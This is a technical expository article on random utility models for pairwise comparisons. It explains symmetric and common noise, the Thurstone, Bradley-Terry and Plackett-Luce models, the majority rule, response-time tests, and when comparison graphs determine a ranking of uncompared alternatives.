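# Random utility models with symmetric noise: when pairwise comparisons of only some alternatives determine a ranking

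## Utilities, noise and comparison graphs

A random utility model is a statistical model of choice. It gives each alternative a fixed utility, adds random noise to each utility every time someone makes a choice, and picks the alternative with the highest total. The noise accounts for variation in choices and outcomes. A judge shown the same two things a week apart may prefer a different one the second time, and the weaker of two chess players sometimes wins. Psychologists, statisticians and economists have used such models for about a century to turn a record of choices into a ranking or a set of scores. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list applications that include journal citations, college sports, animal behaviour, wine tasting, educational assessment and the development of large language models.

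Much of the data consists of pairwise comparisons, which record which of two alternatives won. Most such datasets leave many pairs uncompared, since even 100 alternatives form 4,950 pairs. The assumptions about the noise and the choice of compared pairs determine whether the data are enough to rank all the alternatives, and whether they also show how far apart the alternatives are.

### Utilities and the noise difference

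Take three specimens of handwriting, A, B and C, and a teacher who looks at two at a time and names the better one. (Handwriting is an example that the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used in 1927.) Let the utilities be u_A = 1.39, u_B = 0.69 and u_C = 0. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1, which keeps some later probabilities round. The teacher picks A over B when

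u_A + ε_A > u_B + ε_B,

where ε stands for the noise on that occasion. Rearranged, the condition is ε_B − ε_A < u_A − u_B. The two noises therefore matter only through the noise difference, the noise of one alternative minus the noise of the other. A wins whenever that difference falls short of the utility gap, here 0.69.

For pairs, then, the useful notion of symmetric noise is that the difference between the two noise terms is distributed symmetrically around zero, so that it favours B by any given amount as often as it favours A by that amount. The condition applies to each pair separately, so the distribution can differ between pairs. If A and B are copies of the same sentence and C is another text, the teacher may compare A with B reliably but B with C much less so. Both noise differences can be symmetric even if one has twice the spread of the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr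 and Netzer, 2018) uses a model this general. It specifies a distribution of the utility difference for each pair, with the true gap as its mean, and attaches no noise to single alternatives. This allows for influences specific to a pair, such as one option's obvious dominance over the other.

A common-noise model is stricter. In it the noise difference has the same symmetric distribution for every pair; the literature's word for this is Fechnerian, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner. A single function F, the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference, then converts any utility gap into a probability:

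P(i beats j) = F(u_i − u_j).

The choice function F gives the probability that i beats j when i's utility exceeds j's by d. It rises from 0 to 1 as d increases and equals one half when d is zero. Because the noise is symmetric, F(−d) = 1 − F(d), so the probabilities that i beats j and that j beats i add up to one.

### Thurstone, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce

Thurstone supposed that the impression a specimen evokes varies from one occasion to the next. He defined the psychological scale as the spacing that makes these impressions follow a normal curve, so he did not regard normality as an assumption. His general law allows each specimen its own spread and allows the two impressions in a comparison to correlate. Even after assuming one correlation for the whole series, he counted 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions for n specimens. The smallest soluble problem therefore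 has five specimens, with nine unknowns and ten proportions. The teacher's three specimens would leave five unknowns and at most three proportions.

What people now call the Thurstone model is the simplest of his five cases, Case V, in which all the spreads are equal and the impressions are uncorrelated. If each noise has standard deviation σ, the noise difference has standard deviation √2·σ, and

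F(d) = Φ(d / (√2·σ)),

with Φ the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1, the teacher prefers A to B about 69% of the time and A to C about 84%. Thurstone himself recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

The second model came from chess. Zermelo (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, the English translation of a paper of 1929, starts from tournaments in which every player meets every other equally often and the number of games won settles the ranking. His own problem, as Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, explains, was the imbalanced tournament, where some pairs meet more often than others and a count of wins is no longer fair. Zermelo gave each player a positive strength s and set

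P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and the model is named after them. Writing s_i as e^(u_i) puts the model in common-noise form, with the logistic function F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Specimens A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, so A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5. Odds multiply along a chain in this model, so odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C give odds of 4 to 1 for A over C.

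The Plackett-Luce model, from work by Duncan Luce in 1959 and Robin Plackett in 1975, covers rankings of more than two alternatives. It fills the places from the top, and at each step picks one of the remaining alternatives with probability proportional to its strength. For the ranking A, B, C this gives

4/(4 + 2 + 1) × 2/(2 + 1) = 8/21,

or about 38%. Luce derived the rule from an axiom: the relative chance of picking one alternative over another does not depend on what else is on offer. A is twice as likely a choice as B when the two are alone (2/3 against 1/3) and still twice as likely when C joins them (4/7 against 2/7). If one adds up the rankings in which A stands above B, the total is again 2/3, because the pairwise probabilities of Plackett-Luce are those of Bradley-Terry.

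### From Gumbel noise to the logistic curve

Plackett-Luce is also a random utility model, with independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−x)). This distribution is asymmetric, with a long right tail, and a draw from it falls below the mean about 57% of the time. But the difference between two independent draws has a logistic distribution, which is symmetric.

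Adding the utility u_A shifts the Gumbel curve, and A's noisy value then has distribution function exp(−s_A·e^(−x)), with s_A = e^(u_A). A beats B if A's value lands at some x and B's value lies below it. Multiplying the density of the one by the distribution function of the other, and summing over all x, gives

P(A beats B) = ∫ s_A·e^(−x)·exp(−(s_A + s_B)·e^(−x)) dx.

The substitution t = e^(−x) turns this into s_A times the integral of exp(−(s_A + s_B)·t) over positive t, which is s_A/(s_A + s_B). Dividing the numerator and denominator by s_A gives 1/(1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))), the logistic function of the utility gap. Since this holds for every gap, the noise difference has a logistic distribution.

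*Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) gives an equivalent picture that also explains the rankings. Specimens A, B and C run a race, and their finishing times are independent exponential variables with rates 4, 2 and 1. The negative logarithm of each time is a utility plus Gumbel noise, so the first to finish has the highest noisy value. Exponential times are memoryless, so once A finishes, the race between B and C starts afresh and B wins it with probability 2/3, which is the top-down rule of Plackett-Luce.

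If two noises are independent and have the same distribution, Gumbel or not, then swapping them changes nothing, so their difference has the same distribution as its negative. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, use the word "symmetric" differently, for a model in which each alternative's own noise is symmetric around its mean. With independent noise, their condition implies a symmetric noise difference for every pair. The converse is false, because Plackett-Luce has symmetric noise differences even though its Gumbel noise is skewed.

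Pairwise data cannot be used to determine which way the noise is skewed. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, replaced Gumbel noise with its mirror image, which has the long tail on the left. The difference of two mirrored noises has the same logistic distribution, so pairwise probabilities stay the same, but choices among three or more alternatives change. With mirrored noise, the teacher picks A out of all three specimens 61% of the time instead of 57%, and picks C 10% of the time instead of 14%. In Carson and colleagues' example with five running shoes, the share of the least attractive shoe drops from 7.6% to 3.2% and the leader's rises from 43.7% to 52.7%. Daniel McFadden proved a well-known converse, recounted in Train (2003), *Logit*, that the Luce formula forces the noise to be of the extreme-value type, the family name for Gumbel noise.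 That result requires choices from larger sets, because mirrored noise also produces the Luce formula on pairs.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a rationale that W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh offered in 1967 for preferring one of these curves to another. An impression that is the average of very many small stimuli tends to a normal distribution, which gives the Thurstone model. If the impression is instead the largest of those stimuli, extreme-value theory applies and the comparison follows Bradley-Terry. It is hard to tell whether a teacher's impression of handwriting is an average or a maximum, and for pairs the fitted models are usually very similar.

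### The comparison graph and the outcome graph

Suppose now that the teacher compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C. In the comparison graph, each point is an alternative, and an edge joins two alternatives if the teacher compared them at least once. Here the graph is a path, A–B–C. A graph is connected if we can get from any point to any other along its edges. If the teacher had compared only A with B, C would have no edges, and we could not use the data to rank it against the others.

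Real comparison graphs vary in shape. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, show one from professional tennis that forms clusters by period, one from a group of vervet monkeys in which most animals connect to most others, and one from an educational test that has two sides with edges only between them. They also note that most of the theory assumes, without much comment, that who meets whom is unrelated to the utilities. Knockout tournaments violate this assumption because the winners of each round play each other in the next.

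The outcome graph also records the results, with an arrow from winner to loser for each comparison. Suppose A wins seven of ten comparisons with B, and B wins all ten with C. Arrows run both ways between A and B, but only from B to C. The comparison graph is connected, but no arrows lead out of C in the outcome graph. A Bradley-Terry fit to these data would lower C's utility without limit, because lowering it always makes the observed results more probable. The comparison graph depends only on the schedule, while the outcome graph also depends on chance. If B's true probability of beating C is 2/3, B wins all ten comparisons about 1.7% of the time.

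### Origin and unit

Adding 5 to all three utilities leaves every gap unchanged, and therefore every choice probability. The data can therefore determine utilities only up to a common shift, so an author has to choose an origin, which doesn't affect any prediction. Zhao and Xia set the last alternative's utility to zero. Han, Xu and Chen (2020), in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*, set the first to zero. Vojnovic and Yun (2016), in *Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models*, make all the utilities sum to zero.

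The unit is arbitrary as well. If all utilities and noises are multiplied by 10, the same alternative still has the highest noisy value. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, starts from the same two facts, that choices give information only about utility differences and that the scale of those differences is undetermined. Thurstone dealt with both by taking one specimen's scale value as the origin and its spread as the unit. The usual form of Bradley-Terry fixes the unit implicitly by giving the logistic curve a scale of one, so the noise difference has a standard deviation of about 1.81, compared with 1.41 in the Thurstone model with σ = 1. This is mostly why the same utilities gave 69% and 84% under Thurstone but 67% and 80% under Bradley-Terry.

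Ratios of utility gaps do not change when the origin or unit changes. It is therefore meaningful to say that the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, but a gap of 0.69 is meaningful only relative to a stated noise scale.

### Order, gaps and estimates

One may want three things from such data, and they are easy to confuse. Two concern identification, that is, what we could determine if we knew the exact choice probabilities of the compared pairs, as we would after unlimited comparisons of each pair. The third concerns what a calculation produces from a finite number of comparisons.

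Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define revealed preference relative to a class of models. The probabilities reveal a preference for x over y if every model in the class that reproduces them gives x a utility at least as high as y's. Suppose the teacher's exact probabilities are 2/3 for A over B and 2/3 for B over C. If we assume only that the noise is symmetric, the alternative more likely to win a comparison has the higher utility. A therefore ranks above B and B above C, so A ranks above C even though the two were never compared.

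Symmetric noise alone does not determine the size of the utility gaps, because a small gap with little noise and a large gap with much noise can both yield 2/3. Under a common-noise model with an unknown F, the two gaps are equal because they produce the same probability, provided F is strictly increasing there. Calculating their size requires a fully known F. The logistic function turns 2/3 into a gap of 0.69, and two such gaps predict that A beats C 80.0% of the time. The Thurstone model gives a gap of 0.61, in units of σ, and predicts 80.6%. Both predictions rely on the path through B, since u_A − u_C is the sum of the two gaps along it. Fang and colleagues accordingly treat identifiability as a property of a model together with its comparison graph. Once the origin is fixed, a connected graph is enough for Bradley-Terry, where n − 1 gaps determine all n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities.

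Knowing F is not always enough to recover the utility gap between two alternatives from their comparison probability. With uniform noise between −a and a, one of Vojnovic and Yun's examples, the difference between two noise terms never exceeds 2a, so if one alternative wins with probability one, we can infer only that the gap is at least 2a.

Estimators use win counts rather than exact probabilities. If A beats B with probability 2/3, B still wins the majority of ten comparisons almost 8% of the time, and the two tie another 14% of the time. In a hundred comparisons, A fails to win a majority less than once in a thousand times. An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the data grow. Identification makes consistency possible but does not guarantee it. If the exact probabilities do not determine the order of the alternatives or the gaps between their utilities, more comparisons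 of the same pairs will not determine them either.

### Two ways for the data to grow

"As the data grow" can mean two different things. Zhao and Xia keep the set of alternatives fixed and let the number of rankings increase. In the teacher example, the teacher keeps judging the same three specimens. The share of wins in each compared pair then converges to its exact probability, so whatever those probabilities identify can be estimated from the data.

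Han and colleagues let the number of alternatives increase, while each pair meets with only a small probability and at most a fixed number of times. This is closer to ranking tens of thousands of past and present tennis players. Each new player adds an unknown utility, and no pair meets often enough for its share of wins to settle. If two players meet only once, the share stays at 0 or 1. Estimates can therefore be accurate only by pooling results across the graph. Standard large-sample theory assumes a fixed number of unknowns, so it does not directly apply.

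The choice of error measure also matters when the number of alternatives grows. If the estimated utilities of 9,999 out of 10,000 players are exactly right and one is off by 5, the root-mean-square error is only 0.05, but that one player may still be ranked at the wrong end of the table. With a fixed number of alternatives, such as three, every individual error goes to zero if the average error does, but this is not guaranteed when the number keeps growing. Identifying the ten best players therefore requires the stronger property of uniform consistency, under which the error of even the worst-estimated alternative goes to zero.

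## What symmetric noise reveals about a single pair

Suppose the teacher prefers specimen A to specimen B exactly two times out of three. We can conclude that A has the higher utility only if we make an assumption about the noise. A wins whenever the noisy gap, which is the utility gap u_A − u_B plus the noise difference, is positive. The noise difference averages zero, so the utility gap is the average of the noisy gap. That average depends on both how often the noisy gap is positive and how large it is when A wins and when A loses, but the win probability of 2/3 gives only how often it is positive.

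### Unrestricted noise

If the noise can take any form, choice probabilities reveal no preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove this in *Time Will Tell*, though they don't claim the result is new, and specialists in stochastic choice know it well. For any utilities, their proof constructs noise that reproduces the observed probabilities.

B can be better than A by 1 on average even if A wins two thirds of the time. Suppose A's winning margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B's between 0 and 8. A then wins by 0.5 on average and B by 4, so B's average advantage is 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 1.

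For the general case, let x win with probability p, and let v be any gap in x's favour, zero or larger, that we want to produce. (To favour y instead, swap the labels.) Give the noisy gap a density of 1 − p between −1 and 0 and a density of d between 0 and δ, where

δ = (1 − p + 2v)/p and d = p²/(1 − p + 2v).

The area to the left of zero is 1 − p and the area to the right is δ·d = p, so x wins as often as it should. The mean is

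−(1 − p)/2 + δ²·d/2 = −(1 − p)/2 + (1 − p + 2v)/2 = v.

Since the noise can differ from pair to pair, the same construction works for all pairs at once. Any set of utilities therefore fits any set of choice probabilities strictly between zero and one, and further comparisons would not help.

The same problem arises in a narrower model, where a single draw fixes the utilities of all the alternatives on each occasion, as if the teacher had a complete set of scores in mind that varied from day to day. If we multiply all the scores by a large enough number on the days when B beats A, every choice stays the same, but B's average score ends up higher than A's.

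### The majority rule

If the noise difference is symmetric around zero, the alternative that wins more than half the time has the higher utility. The noisy gap between x and y is then symmetric around the true gap v = u(x) − u(y), so it falls below v half the time. If x wins more than half the time, the noisy gap falls below zero less than half the time, so v must be positive.

The converse needs one more condition. If v is positive, the noisy gap falls below zero at most half the time, but possibly exactly half. Suppose the noise difference is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A utility gap of 0.5 then gives a noisy gap of 1.5 or −0.5, so the two alternatives win equally often despite their different utilities. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the distribution of the noisy gap have no holes. With that condition, x wins more than half the time exactly when u(x)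 exceeds u(y), and an even split means equal utilities.

*The structure of random utility models* (Manski, 1977) appears to contain the earliest statement of the rule in economics. The psychologist Ward Edwards had published a closely related statement about stochastic choice in 1954.

### When the noise difference is symmetric

The majority rule can fail when noise is skewed and its distribution differs between alternatives. It holds for independent Gumbel noise, which is also skewed, because all the alternatives share the same distribution.

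A commuter checks the traffic each morning and takes the faster of two routes. The back road always takes 29 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes plus a delay, which follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so most delays are short and a few are very long. If utility is minus the journey time, the back road has the higher average utility, because the motorway averages 30 minutes. But the motorway is faster on 59% of mornings, so the majority rule would rank it first.

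Symmetric noise can differ between alternatives, or between pairs, without this problem. Doubling the spread of the noise in the earlier Thurstone example would lower A's win rate against B from 69% to 60%, which is still a majority. The noises also don't have to be independent. If they are jointly normal with mean zero, their difference is normal with mean zero whatever their correlation, so the rule holds for Thurstone's general law as well as for Case V.

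If the teacher has a constant bias that tends to favour the specimen on the left, the noise difference is centred in that specimen's favour rather than at zero, so a slightly worse specimen can win the majority when it is on the left. Showing the two specimens in each order equally often corrects this, because the two shifted distributions are mirror images and their mixture is symmetric around the true gap.

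### A lottery example

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which the asymmetry is harder to see in advance. A person chooses repeatedly between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and nothing otherwise, so both options have an expected payment of 1. The utility of an amount m is m^α, where α is a risk parameter. The person avoids risk when α is below 1 and seeks it when α is above 1. For each choice, α is drawn anew from a uniform distribution between 0.4 and 1.4.

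The lottery's utility is (1/20)·20^α = 20^(α−1), and the sure payment's utility is always 1. The noisy gap in the lottery's favour is therefore

20^(α−1) − 1.

This is positive when α exceeds 1, which happens on 40% of occasions, so the person takes the sure payment 60% of the time. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise would conclude that the sure payment has the higher utility. But the average of the noisy gap is

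(20^0.4 − 20^(−0.6))/ln 20 − 1 ≈ 0.05,

and the lottery has the higher mean utility. The sure payment wins by 0.54 on average, while the lottery wins less often but by an average of 0.93. The noisy gap runs from −0.83 to 2.31, and its density at the bottom of that range is twenty times its density at the top.

The risk parameter is distributed symmetrically around 0.9, but the exponential formula that turns it into utility stretches the upper half of the distribution and compresses the lower half. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) makes the general point that symmetric noise in a parameter does not produce symmetric noise in utility. Economists often model risky choice by letting a parameter vary in this way.

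The claim that the majority gets the preference wrong, however, requires a unit of utility that stays the same from one occasion to the next, even as α changes. The formula m^α gives the sure payment a utility of 1 at every α. One could instead divide all utilities by 20^α, so that the top prize always has a utility of 1. This changes no choice on any occasion, but the sure payment now has the higher mean utility, by about 0.05. If the noise represents differences between people, ranking by mean utility amounts to ranking by total welfare, as a utilitarian would, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that this requires units comparable between people.

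### Means and medians

The median of the noisy gap always favours the alternative that wins the majority, whether or not the noise is symmetric. Multiplying the gap by a positive number, even a different one on each occasion, never changes which alternative wins, so it does not change the sign of the median. In the lottery example, the median gap is −0.26, which favours the sure payment, while the mean is 0.05, which favours the other option. Symmetry matters for the majority rule because it makes the mean and the median equal.

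The majority rule can therefore hold even when the noise has no mean. Cauchy noise is symmetric, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and *Time Will Tell* defines the utility gap as a mean, which excludes it. The proof of the majority rule still applies because it uses only the midpoint of the distribution. If each alternative has independent Cauchy noise centred on zero, its utility is the median of its noisy value, and the alternative with the higher median wins more than half the time. With standard Cauchy noise, the teacher would prefer A to B about 61% of the time.

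Choices directly reveal the sign of a median, but utility is defined by means because mean gaps add up across three alternatives. The mean gap between A and C is the sum of the mean gaps between A and B and between B and C. Median gaps need not add up when the noise is asymmetric, and they can even favor A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Majority cycles

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses a standard example of such a circle. On each occasion, a person has one of three rankings with equal probability: x above y above z, y above z above x, or z above x above y. Two of the three rankings put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x. Each alternative therefore beats another two thirds of the time, although the person has a consistent ranking on every occasion.

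If the alternatives have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 from the top of each ranking down, all three have a mean utility of 1. The noisy gap between x and y is 1 on two thirds of occasions and −2 on the rest, so its mean is 0 and its median is 1.

No model with fixed utilities and symmetric noise can produce this pattern. By the majority rule, the three majorities would require u(x) > u(y), u(y) > u(z) and u(z) > u(x), which is impossible. The same contradiction arises if some pairs in the circle split evenly, provided at least one has a strict majority.

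Cycles of this kind are also the only evidence against symmetric noise that choice probabilities can provide. Without one, some model with symmetric noise fits the probabilities, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state in *Time Will Tell*. We can construct such a model by assigning utilities that agree with every majority, then giving each pair normal noise with whatever spread produces the observed probability. The choice probabilities for a single pair can therefore never refute symmetry. Neither can those from the teacher's comparisons of A with B and B with C, since a cycle would also need a comparison of A with C.

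A cycle does not show which assumption failed. The noise may be asymmetric, or the person may have no fixed utilities because their underlying preferences are cyclic.

### Evidence from response times

The majority rule still faces a serious objection. Without a cycle, the choices fit symmetric noise, but they also fit asymmetric noise that reverses the ranking. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) call symmetric noise untestable because nobody observes the noise directly. They are right when the only data are choices from a single pair.

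*Time Will Tell* addresses this by recording how long each choice takes. The paper assumes that response time depends on the size of the noisy gap, with larger gaps giving faster choices. The relation can be any continuous function that falls as the gap grows, provided that the time becomes arbitrarily long as the gap approaches zero and approaches zero as the gap becomes very large. For example, the time might be one second divided by the gap.

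Let x win with probability p. Write T_x(t) for the share of x's wins that take no longer than t, and T_y(t) for the same share of y's wins. The theorem states that x has at least as high a utility as y if, for every deadline t,

p·T_x(t) ≥ (1 − p)·T_y(t).

In words, x must be chosen at least as often as y among the choices made by any given deadline. If x is also chosen more often than y by some deadline, x has strictly higher utility.

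The proof converts times into gaps. Since larger gaps give faster choices, x is chosen by a deadline t exactly when the noisy gap exceeds some size w, and y is chosen by that deadline exactly when the gap is below −w. The condition therefore means that the noisy gap is at least as likely to be above w as below −w for every w, so the proof doesn't require knowing which deadline corresponds to which w. The mean of the noisy gap is the integral, over all positive w, of the probability that the gap is above w minus the probability that it is below −w, so it cannot be negative.

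The majority rule goes wrong when the less-chosen option wins rarely but by large margins. Large margins give fast choices, so we can rule this out if y's wins are not too fast. The limit on their speed depends on p. If x and y win equally often, the share of y's wins completed by any deadline must not exceed the share of x's wins completed by then. If x wins three quarters of the time, the share for y can be up to three times the share for x.

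In the lottery example, the sure payment never wins by more than 0.83, whereas the lottery wins by more than that about 20% of the time. The fastest fifth of all choices would therefore be choices of the lottery. The condition fails for the sure payment, so the analyst does not mistakenly conclude that the sure payment is better. But the analyst cannot use the theorem to conclude that the lottery is better either, because at a very long deadline the condition requires an option to win at least half of all choices, and the lottery wins fewer than half. The theorem can therefore confirm the majority choice or leave the pair undecided, but it cannot rank the minority choice higher.

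Response times also make symmetry testable on a single pair. Suppose the noisy gap is symmetric around a positive v. The probability that it exceeds w equals the probability that it falls below 2v − w, the mirror image of w, which is at least the probability that it falls below −w. Symmetric noise therefore always satisfies the condition, so using response times loses nothing if the noise is symmetric. If the majority winner is behind at some early deadline, as the sure payment is, either the noise is asymmetric or the assumption about speed is wrong. Symmetric noise is also incompatible with an even split in which the two alternatives have different response times.

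Much then depends on the assumption that easier decisions are faster. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite decades of evidence for it, from judgments about which of two numbers is larger to choices between favourite colours. Some of the evidence they cite on choices between delayed payments and between risky prospects relates response times to utilities estimated with a logit model, which already assumes symmetric noise. The perceptual experiments avoid this circularity because the experimenter knows the correct answer. Response times from a single pair cannot test the assumption, because the paper also proves that any such data fit some model in which larger utility gaps give faster choices.

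The assumption might fail if a person picks one option quickly out of habit, or takes longer because its description is longer to read. Random delays unrelated to the noisy gap are less harmful if the noise is symmetric and can take any size, because the condition then still holds. With asymmetric noise, enough random delay could blur the difference between fast and slow wins. In the lottery example, it could hide the lottery's early lead, and we would then wrongly conclude from the theorem that the sure payment is preferred.

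In practice the condition leaves many pairs undecided. The 2024 paper applied it to two earlier experiments on lottery choice. In one, 60 people faced each pair 12 times under each of four experimental conditions, and in the other, 30 people faced each pair 20 times. The condition revealed a preference for about 57% of choices in the first and 77% in the second. With symmetric noise and unlimited data, both figures would have been 100%, but 12 or 20 response times give only a rough estimate of a distribution, so the lower figures are weak evidence of asymmetry. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani wanted a prediction for every pair, so they went back to assuming symmetry.

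The same method helps to interpret majority cycles. In the example with three equally likely rankings, x wins against y by only 1 but loses by 2, so the fastest choices go against the majority and the condition fails. If the condition holds for every pair in a cycle, asymmetric noise around fixed utilities cannot explain the cycle, given the assumption about speed. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the 38% chance over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the 35% chance over the 41% chance in 60%. All three pairs met the condition, and the 2024 paper concludes that this person's preferences were themselves circular. Another participant's cycle, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, failed the condition on one pair and might be due to noise.

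On average across participants, about 19% of majority cycles in the first experiment and 40% in the second met the condition throughout. Some of these may still be due to chance, because the samples were small. A 60% majority in 20 trials is 12 wins, and if two options were equally attractive, a given one would win at least 12 trials about a quarter of the time.

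## Which uncompared pairs can be ranked

With symmetric noise, the majority winner of a compared pair has the higher utility. In a large dataset, most pairs have never been compared, so we have to infer their order from results on other pairs. Which of them we can rank depends on how the noise in one pair relates to the noise in another. Suppose again that we know the exact choice probabilities of every compared pair.

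### Chains of majorities

If the noise is symmetric but may differ freely between pairs, a chain of comparisons can rank two alternatives that were never compared directly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state the general rule that x has at least as high a utility as y if a chain of compared pairs leads from x to y and each alternative in it wins at least half its comparisons with the next. If any alternative in the chain wins more than half its comparisons with the next, x has the higher utility. The rule holds because each link in the chain implies an inequality between two utilities, and these inequalities are transitive.

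A chain of comparisons determines which of two uncompared alternatives ranks higher, but not how often it would win. If A beats B two times out of three and B beats C two times out of three, A might beat C 51% of the time or 99% of the time, since the noise between A and C can have any spread. Many statisticians therefore add a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, under which a higher-ranked alternative does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. A would then beat C at least two times out of three. Common-noise models all satisfy this condition, but so do many others. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that under strong transitivity, the best achievable error in the estimated probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of alternatives n grows. It also shows that no method can estimate the probabilities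 meaningfully under weak transitivity, which only requires the majorities to be consistent.

### Why neighbours must meet

Chaining recovers a complete strict ranking if and only if the compared pairs include all n − 1 pairs of neighbours in the true order (first and second, second and third, and so on).

To see why, suppose x ranks just above y in the true order and nobody compared the two. Now we exchange their utilities. Every other alternative z lies above both or below both, so the gap between x and z keeps its sign and changes only in size, say from v to v′. If we also multiply the noise difference between x and z by v′/v, the gap and the noise scale by the same factor, so x beats z exactly as often as before, and the noise is still symmetric. We do the same for y and for every other z. All the observed probabilities are then unchanged, but y ranks above x.

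Any pair left out of a schedule drawn up beforehand might turn out to be neighbours, so such a schedule can guarantee a full ranking only if it includes every pair. With 100 alternatives, that means 4,950 pairs. Choosing the pairs as results come in requires far fewer. One can insert each new alternative into a growing ranked list by comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on, which takes at most 573 pairs for 100 alternatives. Each of these pairs still needs enough comparisons to settle its majority.

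The exchange also works without the proof's freedom to adjust the noise of each pair, which might seem unreasonable. In the noisy sorting model, the better alternative wins with the same probability, say 70%, whichever two alternatives meet. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking that never met therefore leaves every observed probability unchanged. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) extend this to whole groups in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*. If several alternatives at the top of the ranking have never met one another, reversing the order of the entire group changes no observed probability.

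Their lower bound on the resulting error is high for sparse graphs. In a star graph, for example, 99 alternatives are each compared with one hub but never with each other. No matter which estimator is used or how many times each alternative is compared with the hub, the worst-case mean squared error over the table of pairwise probabilities is at least 0.243. Estimating every probability as one half, without using the data, gives an error of at most 0.2475.

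This is a worst case, in which the alternatives are placed in the comparison graph as unfavourably as possible. Pananjady and colleagues also study random placement. Suppose we split the alternatives at random into two halves and compare all pairs within each half but none across. Each half is then a random sample of the whole, so an alternative that wins 80% of its matches in one half probably ranks about as high overall as one that does so in the other. As the number of alternatives grows, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order goes to zero even though the graph is disconnected, though alternatives close in rank may still be reversed. Random placement does not solve the problem for the star or the path, where nearly every alternative has only one or two opponents and its share of wins is weak evidence of its rank.

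### A shared opponent

Suppose next that the noise is common to all pairs, although we do not know F. Two alternatives that have met the same third one can then be ranked. If x beats z more often than y does,

F(u_x − u_z) > F(u_y − u_z).

If x is chosen over z with a higher probability than y is, then x ranks above y. These probabilities are F(u_x − u_z) and F(u_y − u_z), and F never decreases, so u_x − u_z must be larger than u_y − u_z. If the two probabilities are equal and F is strictly increasing, x and y have equal utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace this argument back to Fechner and Thurstone.

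In a star where a, b and c are each compared only with the hub z, suppose they beat it with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Under symmetry alone, all three rank above z, but their order is undetermined. For example, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, with z at 0, fit these probabilities if the noise differences are normal with standard deviations of 11.8, 3.8 and 1.2. With common noise, the standard deviations must be equal, so the order must be c, b, a.

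A star therefore ranks 100 alternatives with 99 pairs. Other graphs also rank all the alternatives if every two have been compared with each other or with a common third alternative. One example is a graph that divides the alternatives into two groups and compares every member of one with every member of the other.

Ranking x and y by how often each beats z, without comparing them directly, depends on the noise having the same distribution in both pairs. Let x be better than z by 1 and y better than z by 0.8, with normal noise of standard deviation 2 in the pair with x and 1 in the pair with y. Then x beats z 69% of the time and y beats z 79% of the time, so this method wrongly ranks y above x. Allowing for unequal noise has also changed conclusions in practice. Buschena and Zilberman, in work from 2000 that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite, found that a set of risky choices supported alternatives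 to expected utility theory when they assumed equal noise in all pairs. When they let the noise vary, expected utility explained the choices just as well.

If two alternatives beat a shared opponent z with different probabilities, strong transitivity is enough to rank them, because the higher-ranked alternative never does worse against z. In the noisy sorting model, every alternative above z beats z with the same probability, so comparisons with z give no information about the order of those alternatives. Strictly increasing common noise rules out such ties between unequal alternatives.

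Common noise also lets us compare gaps between pairs that share no alternative. If a beats z 80% of the time, z beats w 75% of the time and b beats w 78% of the time, then the gap from a to z is larger than the gap from b to w. Since z is above w, a is further above w than b is, so a ranks above b even though they share no opponent. If b instead beat w 90% of the time, the gap from b to w would be larger than either the gap from a to z or the gap from z to w. The ranking of a and b would then depend on whether it is larger than the sum of those two gaps, which depends on the shape of F.

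### Adding gaps along a path

A fully known and strictly increasing F removes this uncertainty. Each probability then gives the size of a gap,

u_i − u_j = F⁻¹(P(i beats j)),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse of F, and the gaps add up along a path, as they did from A through B to C. A connected comparison graph of any shape is therefore enough to determine every gap and every choice probability, as it was for Bradley-Terry. If the graph contains a loop, the gaps around it must add up to zero, which offers a way to check F.

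When the graph is disconnected, the comparisons cannot rank alternatives in one group against those in another group with no link to it. We can add any number to all the utilities in one group without changing an observed probability. This holds for every F, so the ranking between the groups is also undetermined under the weaker assumptions.

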